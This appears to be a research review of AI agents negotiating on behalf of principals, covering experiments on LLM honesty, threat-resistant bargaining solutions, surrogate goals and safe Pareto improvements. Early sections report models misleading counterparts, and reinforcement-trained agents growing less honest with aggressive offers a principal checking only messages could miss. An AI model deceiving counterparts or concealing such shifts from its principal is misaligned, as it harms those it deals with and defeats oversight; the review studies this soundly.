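In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), language models haggled over cheap goods such as rice and soap. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and seller sent a message and named a price at the same time. Once the buyer's price was at least the seller's, they traded at the average of the two. Depending on the negotiation, both, one or neither of them knew the other's price limit. Each of five models played 320 negotiations against itself, and one of them, GPT-5.2, also rated the honesty and credulity of all five from 0 to 4.

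When only one side knew the other's limit, the informed side's honesty score averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, where 1 means misleading but technically true. The uninformed side's credulity score averaged between 2.3 and 2.7, where 2 means critical and 3 means fairly trusting. The models were not good at profiting from their dishonesty. The uninformed side got between 58% and 70% of the surplus, even though these conditions should have favoured the informed side. Miceli-Barone and colleagues think this happened because the uninformed side opened with ambitious prices and the informed side made concessions towards them.

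Using reinforcement learning to train a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own profit changed this. Training it as a buyer shifted prices in its favour by about 45% of the surplus and lowered its honesty score by 0.35. Training it as a seller lowered honesty by up to 0.72, and in one version the average price exceeded what the object was worth to the untrained buyer. When the model trained against itself in both roles, it closed fewer deals, and total gains fell by up to 14% of the surplus in some conditions. In one example, the trained model's messages were as bland as before but its offers were far more aggressive, so a principal who checks only the counterpart's messages could miss the change.

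The experiment also shows how much easier it is to get honest reports when everyone knows a deal is possible. The seller's limit for a kilogram of rice was always between $1.20 and $2.10, and the buyer's was between $2.10 and $3.00, so a posted price of $2.10 would have produced a sale every time and given neither side a reason to lie.

#### Conceding quickly gives information away

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, ran 15,000 negotiations between five models from 2025. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, and a third of the negotiations had no price that would benefit both sides. Where such a price existed, OpenAI's o3 got the largest share of the surplus in both roles, 47% as a buyer and 77% as a seller. It also had the highest rate of agreement in both. As a seller, it first asked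 for about three times its cost, then conceded quickly.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most accommodating buyer, conceded fastest and got only 24% of the surplus. It also reached agreement least often, in 86% of cases, although it did much better as a seller. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that a buyer who concedes quickly reveals how much it is willing to pay. An agent can thus give away its private information without the counterpart having to lie. But the finding about agreement rests mainly on one model in one role, so it is only weak evidence that accommodating agents close fewer deals.

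They also trained two Qwen3 models, first on examples of negotiation and then by reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1. Training on the examples roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but lowered their rate of agreement. Reinforcement learning restored the agreement rate but reduced their share of the surplus. The reward didn't distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a bad deal, so a designer who trains an agent this way could accidentally make it conflict-averse.

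#### Patience as something to misreport

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, studied a buyer who knows whether demand for a product will be high or low and a seller who doesn't. Nine models conducted 9,840 negotiations over quantity and payment. They reached agreement 98.9% of the time and achieved 95.4% of the possible surplus before accounting for delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical equilibrium. Delay and missed value together reduced the surplus by 33.8%, although this figure reflects steep discounting intended as a stress test. The least capable models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the most capable never did.

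The prompts told both agents how much each side discounted later payoffs. The experimental design could explain part of the variation in how the parties split the surplus, and these numbers accounted for 90% of that part. Liang and Xu point out that a principal can therefore gain by making its agent more or less patient than itself. Each agent in their experiment could take the other's stated patience as fact, but a counterpart in a real negotiation could falsely claim to be in no hurry, and an agent that believed this would be easy to exploit.

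#### Checking messages

Albayaydh and Zhao propose building the rules of negotiation into the standards that agents use to communicate. Software between the agents would check each message against the rules and send back any that broke them, such as an offer made out of turn. In the two-good problem, they compared free conversation with structured messages. With the checks in place, two Llama models reached agreement every time, and average efficiency rose from 68% to 78% for one and from 71% to 83% for the other. But the software can't verify whether an agent's statements about its preferences are true, and Albayaydh and Zhao don't claim their bargaining rules are strategy-proof.

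One test of a strategy-proof procedure used an auction rather than a negotiation. Three bidders submitted sealed bids, and the highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid, so nobody could gain by misstating what the object was worth to them. The winner's true value was 90. One model bid exactly 90 in all 30 trials, while the other did so only once, with bids ranging from 75 to 100. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* reports similar behavior in people, who keep shading their bids even when honesty is strictly better for them.

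The inexact bids did no harm in this auction, because the next bidder's value was only 65 and the right bidder won every time. They would matter more to an agent that treats the counterpart's reports as accurate. Strategy-proofness removes the reason to lie, but a counterpart may still lie out of habit or misunderstand the rules. With a posted price, the counterpart only has to answer yes or no.

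## Removing the counterpart's incentive to make threats

A posted price gives a buyer no reason to lie about what it would pay, but the buyer can still threaten to damage the seller's shop unless the price comes down. A conflict-averse agent is an obvious target for such threats. To prevent counterparts from gaining anything by threatening the agent, its designer first needs a way to tell threats from ordinary bargaining pressure.

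### Threats, warnings and refusals to deal

Someone who resolves never to give in to threats may go too far. A reader of *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* warned that such a person could ignore a bank that will repossess their house if they stop paying the mortgage. But the bank would want to take the house even if warning the borrower could not influence them.

To make the distinction precise, let D be the *default* outcome, which is what happens if the parties make no new agreement and the counterpart simply does what is best for itself. Suppose the counterpart commits to bring about some other outcome, H, unless the negotiator gives it what it wants. This commitment is a *threat* if

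u_N(H) < u_N(D) and u_C(H) ≤ u_C(D),

so that H would hurt the negotiator and bring the counterpart no benefit. The counterpart's only reason to commit to H is to change what the negotiator does. *Extortion and trade negotiations* defines extortion in nearly the same way, but also requires that giving in leave the victim worse off than the default.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* gives a simple example of a threat. One party has a button that would destroy the other's $10,000 at a cost of $500 to itself, and says it will press the button unless the other pays $1,000. This is a threat because by default nobody would press the button. A bank that says it will repossess if the borrower stops paying is only giving a *warning*, because repossession is the default once the borrower stops paying. A counterpart that refuses to deal for less than 7 out of 10 is making an unfair demand but not a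 threat, because its refusal leaves the negotiator with the breakdown payoff, which is the default.

Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, proposes a similar test for contract law. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce a change to a contract because one party obtained it by threatening to do something otherwise lawful, and legal scholars have struggled to explain when and why. Elhauge's answer is that a threat is coercive if it is *contrived*, meaning that the threatened action would not have happened if nobody could make threats. He argues that a ban on contrived threats would benefit both parties when they first sign the contract:

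- If a supplier really will stop delivering at the old price, silencing it doesn't help the buyer. The deliveries stop anyway, and the buyer loses the chance to offer a better price.
- If the supplier would have kept delivering, silencing it preserves the original contract. The ban doesn't prevent useful changes either. If later delivery would gain the supplier 10 and cost the buyer 6, the supplier can offer the buyer 7 to agree to it.

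A single demand can be part warning and part threat. In one of Elhauge's examples, a supplier has agreed to sell metal castings for 50 cents each, but the price of metal rises. Rivals now charge 55 cents and can't deliver for several months. Refusing to deliver for less than 55 cents may be a genuine warning, but holding out for 75 cents is a contrived threat, because a smaller increase would have been enough to keep the supplier delivering.

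A contrived threat may still be credible. A supplier that would lose money by never delivering can withhold its goods one day at a time, and each day's delay is worthwhile if it expects the buyer to give in soon. Making a threat can also change what the threatener wants to do afterwards, for example because backing down would mean losing face. Standard game theory usually assumes that sending a message doesn't change the sender's payoffs. *Credible Threats* (2025) drops this assumption by letting payoffs depend on what the players believe.

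Elhauge's parties have a contract that sets the default, but other parties often disagree about what the default is. *Extortion and trade negotiations* gives the example of the Cuban missile crisis. The Americans thought the default was a Cuba without nuclear missiles, while the Soviets thought it was that countries could station missiles on their allies' territory, as the Americans had in Turkey. In Chicken, each driver can describe the other's refusal to swerve as the threat. A designer who wants an agent to treat threats differently from other demands therefore has to specify the default.

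### Measuring the gain from threats

We define the *threat gain* of a policy π as what a counterpart can earn against it when it is able to commit to harm, minus what it can earn when it isn't:

T(π) = max over all σ of u_C(π, σ) − max over σ without threats of u_C(π, σ).

The threat gain is never negative, because a counterpart that can make threats can also choose not to. In the button example, an agent that pays $1,000 when threatened, and never more, has a threat gain of $1,000. An agent that never pays has a threat gain of 0, since the counterpart does best by leaving the button alone.

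An agent can have a threat gain of 0 and still be exploitable. In the division of 10, a counterpart can take everything from an agent that accepts any offer, so it gains nothing more by making a threat.

An agent can also have a positive threat gain and still seem to be bargaining fairly. Suppose the counterpart can destroy 4 units of the agent's property if the talks fail. Nash's solution then gives the counterpart 7, the same as if the agent itself disliked breakdown by 4, and a benchmark based on that solution won't reveal the problem. The threat gain does reveal it. The counterpart would have received only 5 without the power to destroy anything, so the threat gain is 2.

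### Nash's variable threats and the coco value

Nash extended his bargaining theory in 1953 to parties that can choose what will happen if they fail to agree. Kalai and Kalai (2011) describe this *variable-threat bargaining* in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*. Each party first names the strategy it would follow after a breakdown, and the two strategies together determine the breakdown payoffs. The parties then reach the deal that Nash's solution selects for those payoffs, so each party names the strategy that will get it the best deal, even one it would hate to carry out.

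In the division of 10, the counterpart raises its share by (h − k)/2 when it threatens an action that would reduce its own payoff by k and the negotiator's by h. Either side therefore gains by threatening any action that would hurt the other more than itself. If both sides can do 4 units of harm without hurting themselves, the threats cancel out and each gets 5. But this power raises either side's share by 2, so each may give up as much as 2 to acquire it. If both do, each ends up with 3.

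Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games Revisited*, show that when two fully informed parties can pay each other money, all the major theories of this kind give the same answer. They call this answer the *coco value*, short for "cooperative-competitive", because it splits the game into two parts. In the cooperative part, the parties maximise their total payoff and share it equally. In the competitive part, each tries to get as far ahead of the other as possible, and the winner receives half of the resulting lead. The counterpart's coco value is therefore

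½ × (largest total payoff) + ½ × (value to the counterpart of the zero-sum game with payoff u_C − u_N).

Their example concerns two hot-dog vendors who each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first vendor earns $3 per customer and the second $1, and they split the customers if they choose the same place:

| | Second vendor at airport | Second vendor at beach |
|---|---|---|
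| **First vendor at airport** | 120/40 | 240/200 |
| **First vendor at beach** | 600/80 | 300/100 |

The two vendors can earn at most $680 together, so each starts with $340. In the competitive part, both go to the beach, where the first vendor earns $200 more than the second, so half of that difference, $100, moves from the second vendor's share to the first's. The first vendor ends up with $440 and the second with $240. To reach this split, the first vendor works at the beach and pays the second $160 to work at the airport. Neither has made a threat here, because each would go to the beach for its own profit if they failed to agree.

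#### When one option is harmful

Now suppose Bob has three options and Alice can do nothing except pay him:

| Bob's option | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff | Total | Bob's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore Alice | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Help Alice | 8 | 2 | 10 | −6 |
| Hurt Alice | −6 | 3 | −3 | 9 |

If Bob has only the first two options, his coco value is 10/2 + 4/2 = 7. He helps Alice, who pays him 5 and keeps 3. The third option raises his largest possible lead to 9 and his coco value to 10/2 + 9/2 = 9.5. He still helps Alice, but she now pays him 7.5 and keeps 0.5. Bob's threat gain is 2.5, even though he would never choose to hurt Alice for its own sake.

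In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, Diffractor objects that the coco value encourages everyone to invent nastier ways to hurt each other. If one party develops an option that costs it nothing and that the other party would pay $1,000 to avoid, the first party's coco value rises by $500.

Kalai and Kalai derive the coco value from five axioms, so anyone who rejects the value has to give up at least one of them:

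1. The parties' payoffs add up to the largest possible total.
2. If one party does better than the other in every outcome, it also has the higher value.
3. Adding a constant to a party's payoffs adds the same constant to its value.
4. An extra option that only mixes existing options changes nothing.
5. An extra option never lowers the value of the party that gains it.

Diffractor rejects the fifth axiom. Alice might pay a lot to someone who will otherwise hurt her through no choice of their own, and the axiom would then require her to pay at least as much to someone who has harmless alternatives and threatens her anyway. The game of Chicken also counts against the axiom, because a driver whose car can't turn does better than one who can swerve.

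Diffractor's first remedy was to allow only fallback strategies that each party would want to follow after a breakdown, and to split the remaining surplus equally. In the example, Bob would fall back on ignoring Alice and get 7. But this solution is very sensitive to Bob's preferences. If hurting Alice were worth 4.01 to Bob instead of 3, it would become his preferred fallback and his share would jump to just over 10. A principal would then have good reason to build an agent with a slight taste for hurting people, and one commenter on the post raised a similar concern. Elhauge notes the same kind of problem with anger, which people may work up to make their threats believable.

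### The ROSE value

In 2022 Diffractor proposed another solution, the *ROSE value*, which removes the gain from simple threats without such jumps. Its main requirement is *threat-resistance*. Suppose every party has buttons that destroy the others' payoffs, and can press them without lowering its own payoff or giving up any other action. A solution is threat-resistant if adding these buttons doesn't change anyone's final payoff, however much damage they can do.

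When one side can only pay the other, the ROSE value is easy to calculate. If Alice offered nothing, Bob would ignore her and get 4. She therefore offers him 2 plus a cent, just enough to make helping her slightly better for him. Leaving out the cent, Bob gets 4 and Alice gets 6. Bob's option to hurt Alice doesn't affect the result, because he would not choose it if she offered him nothing.

| Solution | Bob can't hurt Alice | Bob can hurt Alice | Bob's threat gain |
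|---|---|---|---|
| Coco value | Alice 3, Bob 7 | Alice 0.5, Bob 9.5 | 2.5 |
| ROSE value | Alice 6, Bob 4 | Alice 6, Bob 4 | 0 |

Alice does better under the ROSE value even when Bob can't hurt her, because she gets the entire surplus of 6 from his help.

#### Why no other solution works in this case

Diffractor proved that when one side can only pay, the ROSE value is the only solution that meets five conditions. Each party gets at least its security value, duplicate options change nothing, the parties reach the largest possible total, extra options never hurt Bob, and the solution is threat-resistant. The coco value meets all of these except the last. In our example, the proof goes as follows:

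1. Start with a simpler game in which Bob can either help Alice, which gives her 8 and him 2, or press a special button that gives her 6 and him 4. Alice is sure of at least 6 and Bob can guarantee himself 4. Since the total can't exceed 10, they must get exactly 6 and 4.
2. Give Bob buttons that destroy any amount of either party's payoff. By threat-resistance, the solution is still 6 and 4.
3. Add Bob's options to ignore or hurt Alice. He could already produce the same results by pressing the special button and destroying 6 of Alice's payoff, or 12 of hers and 1 of his own. These options are duplicates, so nothing changes.
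4. Take away the special button and the destructive ones, which leaves Bob with his three original options. Losing options can't help him, so he gets at most 4. He can still guarantee himself 4 by ignoring Alice, so he gets exactly 4. The total must be 10, so Alice gets 6.

The condition that extra options never hurt Bob is the coco axiom that Diffractor rejects in general. It is more reasonable here because Alice can respond to Bob's new options only by paying.

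#### When both sides can act

ROSE stands for "random-order surplus extraction". To extend the idea to two parties who can both act, imagine a coin toss that decides who commits first. The first party chooses an action and pays the other just enough to respond in the way that maximises their total. The most that the negotiator can extract in this way is

E_N = max over π of [max over σ of (u_N + u_C) − max over σ of u_C].

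The first term in the brackets is the largest total that the parties can reach once the negotiator has committed to π. The second is what the counterpart could get by simply doing what is best for itself, which the negotiator has to match. The party that commits second then suggests the best outcome in the whole game, gives the first party what it could have extracted, and keeps the rest. If M is the largest total in the game, averaging over the coin toss gives

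negotiator's ROSE value = ½M + ½(E_N − E_C),

counterpart's ROSE value = ½M + ½(E_C − E_N).

The parties split the largest total equally, then adjust for the difference in how much each could extract by going first. In the example, Alice can extract 10 − 4 = 6 and Bob can extract 4, so she gets 5 + 1 = 6 and he gets 5 − 1 = 4.

The formula also shows why buttons that only destroy value don't help Bob. If he commits to destroying 100 of Alice's payoff whatever she does, the total and the amount he has to match both fall by 100, so the amount he can extract stays the same.

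### Threats that still work

A more selective threat can still benefit the agent making it. Suppose Alice can stay in a market, which gives her 6 and Bob 0, or leave, which gives her 0 and Bob 4. She does best by staying, so the ROSE value is 6 for Alice and 0 for Bob. Now suppose Bob can make Alice lose 100 *only if she stays*. If he commits to this first, her best response is to leave, and he gets 4. The ROSE value becomes 4 for Alice and 2 for Bob, so Bob's threat gain is 2.

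This is less than the 5 Bob would get under the coco value. Making the harm ten times worse wouldn't increase Bob's gain under ROSE, because the gain depends on what he wins when Alice leaves. Diffractor notes that if both sides become very good at such *conditional threats*, the result approaches a coin toss over who gets their way completely. In a later note, Diffractor reported finding a different solution that provably avoids this problem, but said a lot of work remained.

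When parties can't pay each other money, there can be several ROSE solutions, and the parties may disagree about which to use. Diffractor tentatively suggests treating that disagreement as a new bargaining problem and applying the method again, which should narrow the disagreement each time. All the ROSE solutions are at least as good for both parties as tossing a coin to decide who gets their favourite outcome, subject to the other's right to walk away. Nash's solution doesn't always meet this standard. Comparing a proposed deal with the coin toss is a convenient check, and the coin toss gives neither party a reason to lie about which outcome it prefers.

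Extending the method to more than two parties caused another problem. Diffractor first used the *Shapley value*, which adds the parties to a group in random order and pays each the average amount by which it raises the group's value. Suppose several people share a house with a bomb that will explode unless somebody puts a dollar into it. We can treat the bomb as a party that gets 0 if it explodes and −1 if it doesn't. Almost any group that it joins becomes a dollar worse off, so in a house of nine people its Shapley value is −0.8. This is less than the 0 it gets by exploding, so it explodes. Diffractor fixed this by randomising the order in which individual parties make commitments, instead of dividing them into two teams. This version gives each party at least its security value, but Diffractor hasn't proved that it always provides a solution when parties can't pay each other.

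Economists haven't generally tried to remove threats from such measures. Kohlberg and Neyman, in *Cooperative strategic games*, define a value for games with any number of players that deliberately includes the players' ability to threaten each other. That is reasonable for estimating how much a player's position is worth, but a principal who wants to discourage threats shouldn't use such a value to decide what its agent will concede.

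### Bread that has already been baked

One commenter on the ROSE value asked how an honest baker could make a living. Suppose Bob has baked a loaf that he can either give to Alice or throw away. He has no use for it himself, so the ROSE value has Alice pay him one cent. If the ingredients cost $1, he loses 99 cents and won't bake again.

The commenter answered that Bob should phone Alice before baking. He can still save the dollar then, so she has to promise him $1.01. If there is only a 50% chance that she will want bread, she can promise $1.01 regardless or $2.02 if she turns out to want it. Bob then covers his costs but makes only a cent of profit, however much Alice values the bread.

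This is a general problem when surplus depends on an earlier investment. Once a party has spent the money, refusing to deal won't recover it, so a solution that looks only at the party's current options ignores the cost. An equal split is better but still prevents some worthwhile investments. If the bread is worth $5 to Alice, Bob gets $2.50 and makes a profit, but he won't bake a loaf that is worth less than $2 to her, even though any loaf worth more than the $1 it costs to bake would create a surplus. The parties can avoid this by agreeing on a price before anyone invests. An evaluator should likewise calculate the benchmark payoff from the parties' positions before the investment, or an agent that forces suppliers to accept low prices after they have invested will seem to be bargaining fairly.

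The early agreement also has to hold. If Alice later refuses to take the bread unless Bob cuts the price, her threat counts as contrived under Elhauge's test, because she wants the bread and would have bought it at the agreed price. Elhauge argues for banning contrived threats partly because people who expect them invest less in the relationship. The baker example shows that removing all of one side's bargaining power can also discourage investment.

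The result also depends on how we model the sale. If it is a negotiation in which both parties have to agree on a price, the ROSE solution is halfway between what the bread is worth to each, or $2.50 for the $5 loaf. If Bob only chooses between giving the bread away and throwing it out, he gets a cent. Bob is entitled to insist on a price in the first model, but in the second he can only do so by committing to waste the bread. An agent that dismisses every such commitment as a threat will treat honest sellers badly.

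### Whether a conflict-averse agent can ignore threats

Under the ROSE value, an agent's aversion to conflict does not necessarily reduce its share. In the division of 10, the agent gets 5 whether it values breakdown at 0 or at −4, because the most that either side can extract by going first is 10. If the counterpart could demand payments on top of the 10, it could extract 14 from an agent that values breakdown at −4, and the agent's share would fall to 5 + ½(10 − 14) = 3, the same as under Nash's solution. A designer can prevent this by giving the agent no access to the principal's other money.

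But a counterpart doesn't have to accept the ROSE value, and an agent that refuses its threats will sometimes suffer the harm. Suppose every counterpart has the $10,000 button and demands $1,000 from an agent that pays. If the agent never pays, a fraction q of counterparts press the button anyway. Refusing costs the principal $10,000 × q on average, so it is better than paying if q is below 10%. If the agent dislikes the harm twice as much as its principal does, it will prefer to refuse only if q is below 5%.

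Giving in with a suitable probability reduces the agent's losses from refusing threats, but this works only if threats are expensive to carry out. If a counterpart gains $1,000 when the agent pays and loses $500 when it carries out the threat, it makes no profit on average as long as the agent pays less than a third of the time. If carrying out the threat costs the counterpart nothing, any chance of payment makes the threat profitable.

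As with unfair demands, the principal has to bind the agent, and counterparts need to know that it is bound. The same commitment technology can also help counterparts. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that the ability to make credible commitments may also make threats and extortion credible. It adds that such commitments may be believable only if no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand these decisions to AI agents.

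Letting both sides read each other's code doesn't determine who gives in. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that a threatener might see that the victim will refuse, and so make no threat, but the victim might equally see that the threatener has committed to carrying out the threat, and so give in. DiGiovanni makes a similar point in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* about *updateless* agents, which follow the policy they would have chosen before learning anything that weakens their position. If both sides ignore each other's commitments because they are updateless, the victim refuses and the threatener carries out the threat.

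A principal can also try to make threats more costly to carry out. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, the victim gets a button of its own, which destroys $2,000 of the threatener's money and $1,000 of the victim's. If the victim is certain to retaliate, carrying out the original threat costs the threatener $2,500 instead of $500, while the harm to the victim rises from $10,000 to $11,000. The harm is then 4.4 times the cost instead of 20 times. However, a conflict-averse agent that has just lost $10,000 may be unwilling to spend another $1,000 on retaliation, so the principal would have to bind it to do that as well. Outsiders may also find it hard to distinguish preparing to retaliate from preparing to attack.

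There is little evidence on how language models respond to threats. For *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens the person an agent works for. In preliminary tests, some models seemed inclined never to give in, although the researchers doubt that this is a reasonable strategy. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to harmful ones. The researchers suggest this is because people rarely make truly pointless threats in the text that models are trained on, so models may learn to treat any threat as worth avoiding. They changed the prompts to prevent both kinds of behaviour, so their main results don't show how often models give in without those changes. Some of the models they used also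 date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may respond differently.

An agent that pays to stop someone else from baking has a high threat gain even against counterparts that can't harm its principal. This weakness should be easier to fix than a fear of real harm, because the principal loses nothing when the agent refuses a pointless threat. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open how often an agent should give in to harmful threats. They instead propose surrogate goals, which redirect threats towards something the principal doesn't mind losing.

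## Making breakdown less harmful without lowering demands

An agent that refuses threats and unfair demands will sometimes suffer the breakdown it risked, but giving in more often would encourage more demands. The parties can avoid this trade-off if they bargain exactly as before and change only what happens when the talks fail. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give the example of two parties that would otherwise go to war over some territory. The two parties could avoid the deaths by replacing the war with a lottery that gives each of them the same chance of getting the territory as it had of winning the war.

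Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, studied such changes under the name *safe Pareto improvements*. Suppose a change f turns each pair of policies (π, σ) into a new pair. It is a safe Pareto improvement if

u_N(f(π, σ)) ≥ u_N(π, σ) and u_C(f(π, σ)) ≥ u_C(π, σ) for every π and σ,

and at least one party does strictly better in some case. The change is "safe" because nobody has to predict how the talks would have gone. The parties don't have to agree on what is fair either, which is where policies from different equilibria ran into trouble.

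A safe Pareto improvement doesn't make an agent less exploitable. An agent that accepts every offer never causes a breakdown, so its principal gains nothing when breakdowns become less harmful. The improvement benefits only principals whose agents sometimes refuse offers.

### Surrogate goals

A *surrogate goal* is something harmless that an agent comes to care about, so that others threaten that instead of something the principal values. In Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017), Alice fears death threats, so she gives herself a strong dislike of platinum spheres exactly 42.82 cm in diameter. A blackmailer can now threaten to create such a sphere instead of to kill her, and if she refuses and he carries out the threat, she is still alive.

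We can apply this to the counterpart with a button that destroys $10,000 of the principal's money at a cost of $500 to itself, and which demands $1,000. Suppose the principal makes its agent care as much about the counterpart burning $500 of its own money as about losing the $10,000. The principal's payoff comes first:

| | Threat to destroy the $10,000 | Threat to burn $500 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent pays** | −1,000/1,000 | −1,000/1,000 |
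| **Agent refuses** | −10,000/−500 | 0/−500 |

If the agent pays 60% of the time in response to either threat, the counterpart averages 0.6 × 1,000 − 0.4 × 500 = $400 whichever threat it makes. The principal's average loss falls from $4,600 to $600, but the threat gain is still $400, so the agent is as exploitable as before.

The counterpart in this example has no reason to prefer the harmless threat. A designer can give it a reason by making the agent slightly less likely to give in to the ordinary threat, or by letting the counterpart get the same response for burning $490, which raises its average to $404.

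Baumann describes several other requirements:

- **Credibility.** The counterpart has to believe that the agent really has the surrogate goal. If it doesn't, it makes the ordinary threat and the agent responds as it always would have, so the principal is no worse off.
- **No interference.** The agent shouldn't spend its principal's money preventing harmless events that nobody is using as a threat. It could care about the spheres only when somebody makes them to carry out a threat.
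- **Separate targets.** The counterpart shouldn't be able to hit both goals with one action, or find it worthwhile to threaten both.
- **Neutrality.** Threatening the agent should be about as attractive as before. If it becomes more attractive, the agent will face more threats. If it becomes less attractive, threateners may punish the principal for adopting the goal.

Private information makes neutrality difficult, as Baumann discusses in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*. Suppose only the counterpart knows that destroying the $10,000 would cost it just $300. The ordinary threat then earns it $480 on average, so it won't switch to burning $500.

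Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can treat the two kinds of threat alike. Explaining the surrogate goal in the prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning worked much better, as did a three-step method in which the model checks whether a message threatens the surrogate goal, rewrites it as the corresponding ordinary threat, and then responds to the rewritten version without seeing any mention of surrogate goals. The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. When money was at risk of burning but nobody had made a threat, it changed the models' behaviour by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning. The experiment covered only the threatened agent's responses, so it doesn't show that a counterpart would redirect its threats.

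### Softening a conflict without changing incentives

Making conflict less harmful can backfire if it changes what the parties want to do. In the version of Chicken below, the second column gives the original payoffs, the third replaces the crash with a harmless 0/0, and the fourth moves every payoff halfway towards 5. The last two rows describe the equilibrium in which both drivers randomise:

| | Original game | Harmless crash | Every payoff halfway to 5 |
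|---|---|---|---|
| **Both go straight** | −9/−9 | 0/0 | −2/−2 |
| **Only the negotiator goes straight** | 5/1 | 5/1 | 5/3 |
| **Only the counterpart goes straight** | 1/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 |
| **Both swerve** | 3/3 | 3/3 | 4/4 |
| **Chance that each goes straight** | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| **Average payoff to each** | 2.67 | 1.67 | 3.83 |

When the crash is harmless, the drivers go straight four times as often. They collide 44% of the time instead of 3%, and both are worse off on average than in the original game. In the last column, each payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5. Rescaling payoffs this way doesn't change how a driver ranks any two gambles, so both drivers have the same reasons to swerve as before, but they get more in every case.

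The last column comes from Sauerberg and Oesterheld's *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026). They assume that parties play two games the same way if the games differ only in labels and in such rescaling, and that nobody uses an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does. In their example, the counterpart has one such option, conceding, which gives the negotiator 8 and the counterpart 0. The counterpart would never concede without an agreement, but the two can agree to use this option and share the 8. For instance, if only the negotiator chooses to go straight, the counterpart concedes and receives 3 in return. If both choose to go straight, they crash with a probability of 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, for an average of −2 each.

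#### Promises that others can check afterwards

To carry out this agreement, the drivers write their choices on paper, reveal them together, and then do what they promised for that pair of choices. The written choices form a *token game*, whose only consequences come from the promises. Oesterheld and Conitzer's original proposal had principals instruct their representatives to value outcomes differently, which is hard for outsiders to verify. In a token game, anyone who sees the papers can check whether the drivers kept their word.

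*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies three kinds of promises whose violation others can detect by watching the game. The parties can promise not to use certain actions, to act on the result of a token game, or to act on how they would have played by default, if they can credibly reveal it. Deciding whether promises of a given kind can produce a safe Pareto improvement is computationally easy in some cases and hard in others. Detecting a broken promise doesn't undo the damage, so the parties still need a court, a deposit or a valuable reputation to deter violations.

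The 2026 paper adds payments to outsiders. If the counterpart in Chicken couldn't concede, every outcome except the crash would already have the largest possible total, 6, so payments between the drivers couldn't help. But the drivers can sell an outsider a security that pays 24 if both choose to go straight. When that happens, both swerve instead, pay the outsider, and end up with −9 each, the same as if they had crashed. An outsider who expects each driver to choose to go straight a sixth of the time will pay up to 24/36 = 2/3 for the security. At that price, each driver gains 1/3 whatever happens, the cars never collide, and the incentives stay the same. The scheme only works if the drivers have enough money to cover the payment and don't commit to reckless driving beforehand to raise the price.

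In randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that token games with payments made safe Pareto improvements possible much more often than earlier methods. But payments also let the parties shift gains from one side to the other, which made it harder to agree on which improvement to use. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem, and it could bring back the disagreement the improvement was meant to make harmless.

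### Renegotiation between programs

DiGiovanni and colleagues address the selection problem for agents that can read each other's programs. In their example, two AI assistants have to agree on one of three slots for a meeting between their principals. The first slot is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, the second slot reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants don't agree, both principals get 0. Each assistant may reasonably insist on its principal's favourite slot if it expects the other to yield, but if both insist, both principals get 0.

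A *renegotiation program* gives them a second chance:

1. It checks whether the counterpart's program is also a renegotiation program. If not, it follows its default policy.
2. If so, it works out what the two default policies would do against each other.
3. If both programs propose the same improvement on that outcome, it carries out its part of the improvement.
4. If they don't, it sticks to the default outcome.

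Here, both programs could propose the third slot whenever the assistants would have insisted on different ones. Each principal then gets 1 instead of 0, and neither assistant has lowered its demand.

The programs might still propose different improvements. In a more advanced version, each program lists the outcomes it would accept, which can depend on the other program, and the two select a Pareto-optimal outcome from those on both lists. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a party never loses by adding certain fallbacks to its list. These fallbacks give each party at least the lowest payoff it could get in any Pareto-optimal outcome. They raise the counterpart's payoff only if it was below that level, and then only to that level. In a dispute over how to divide something, that level is what a party gets by conceding fully. If both parties add these fallbacks, each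 gets at least that much.

*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a summary of this work, describes two countries dividing a territory worth 100, where each would lose 50 in a war. The procedure guarantees each country at least 0, which is what it would get by handing over the whole territory. A higher guarantee isn't possible in general, because a country may be almost certain that its rival will offer it the whole territory as the fallback. That country then does best by proposing the same fallback, which leaves no room for one that is better for the rival.

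The earlier version of Chicken, in which each driver gets −100 in a crash, shows why the fallback shouldn't be more generous. If only one driver swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 5. If the negotiator offered a fallback of 0/0, a counterpart that was about to swerve could do better by going straight and waiting for the fallback. With a fallback of −1/−1, it would gain nothing by doing this. The drivers could reach −1/−1 by both swerving and each giving up 1.

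The result depends on several assumptions:

- The parties know each other's payoffs and can verify each other's programs, including how each would have responded to a different program.
- They choose their programs independently, so neither can influence the other by committing first.
- Neither expects the counterpart to bargain harder against it just because it is willing to renegotiate.
- When two programs are equally good for a party, it picks the one that is more willing to renegotiate.

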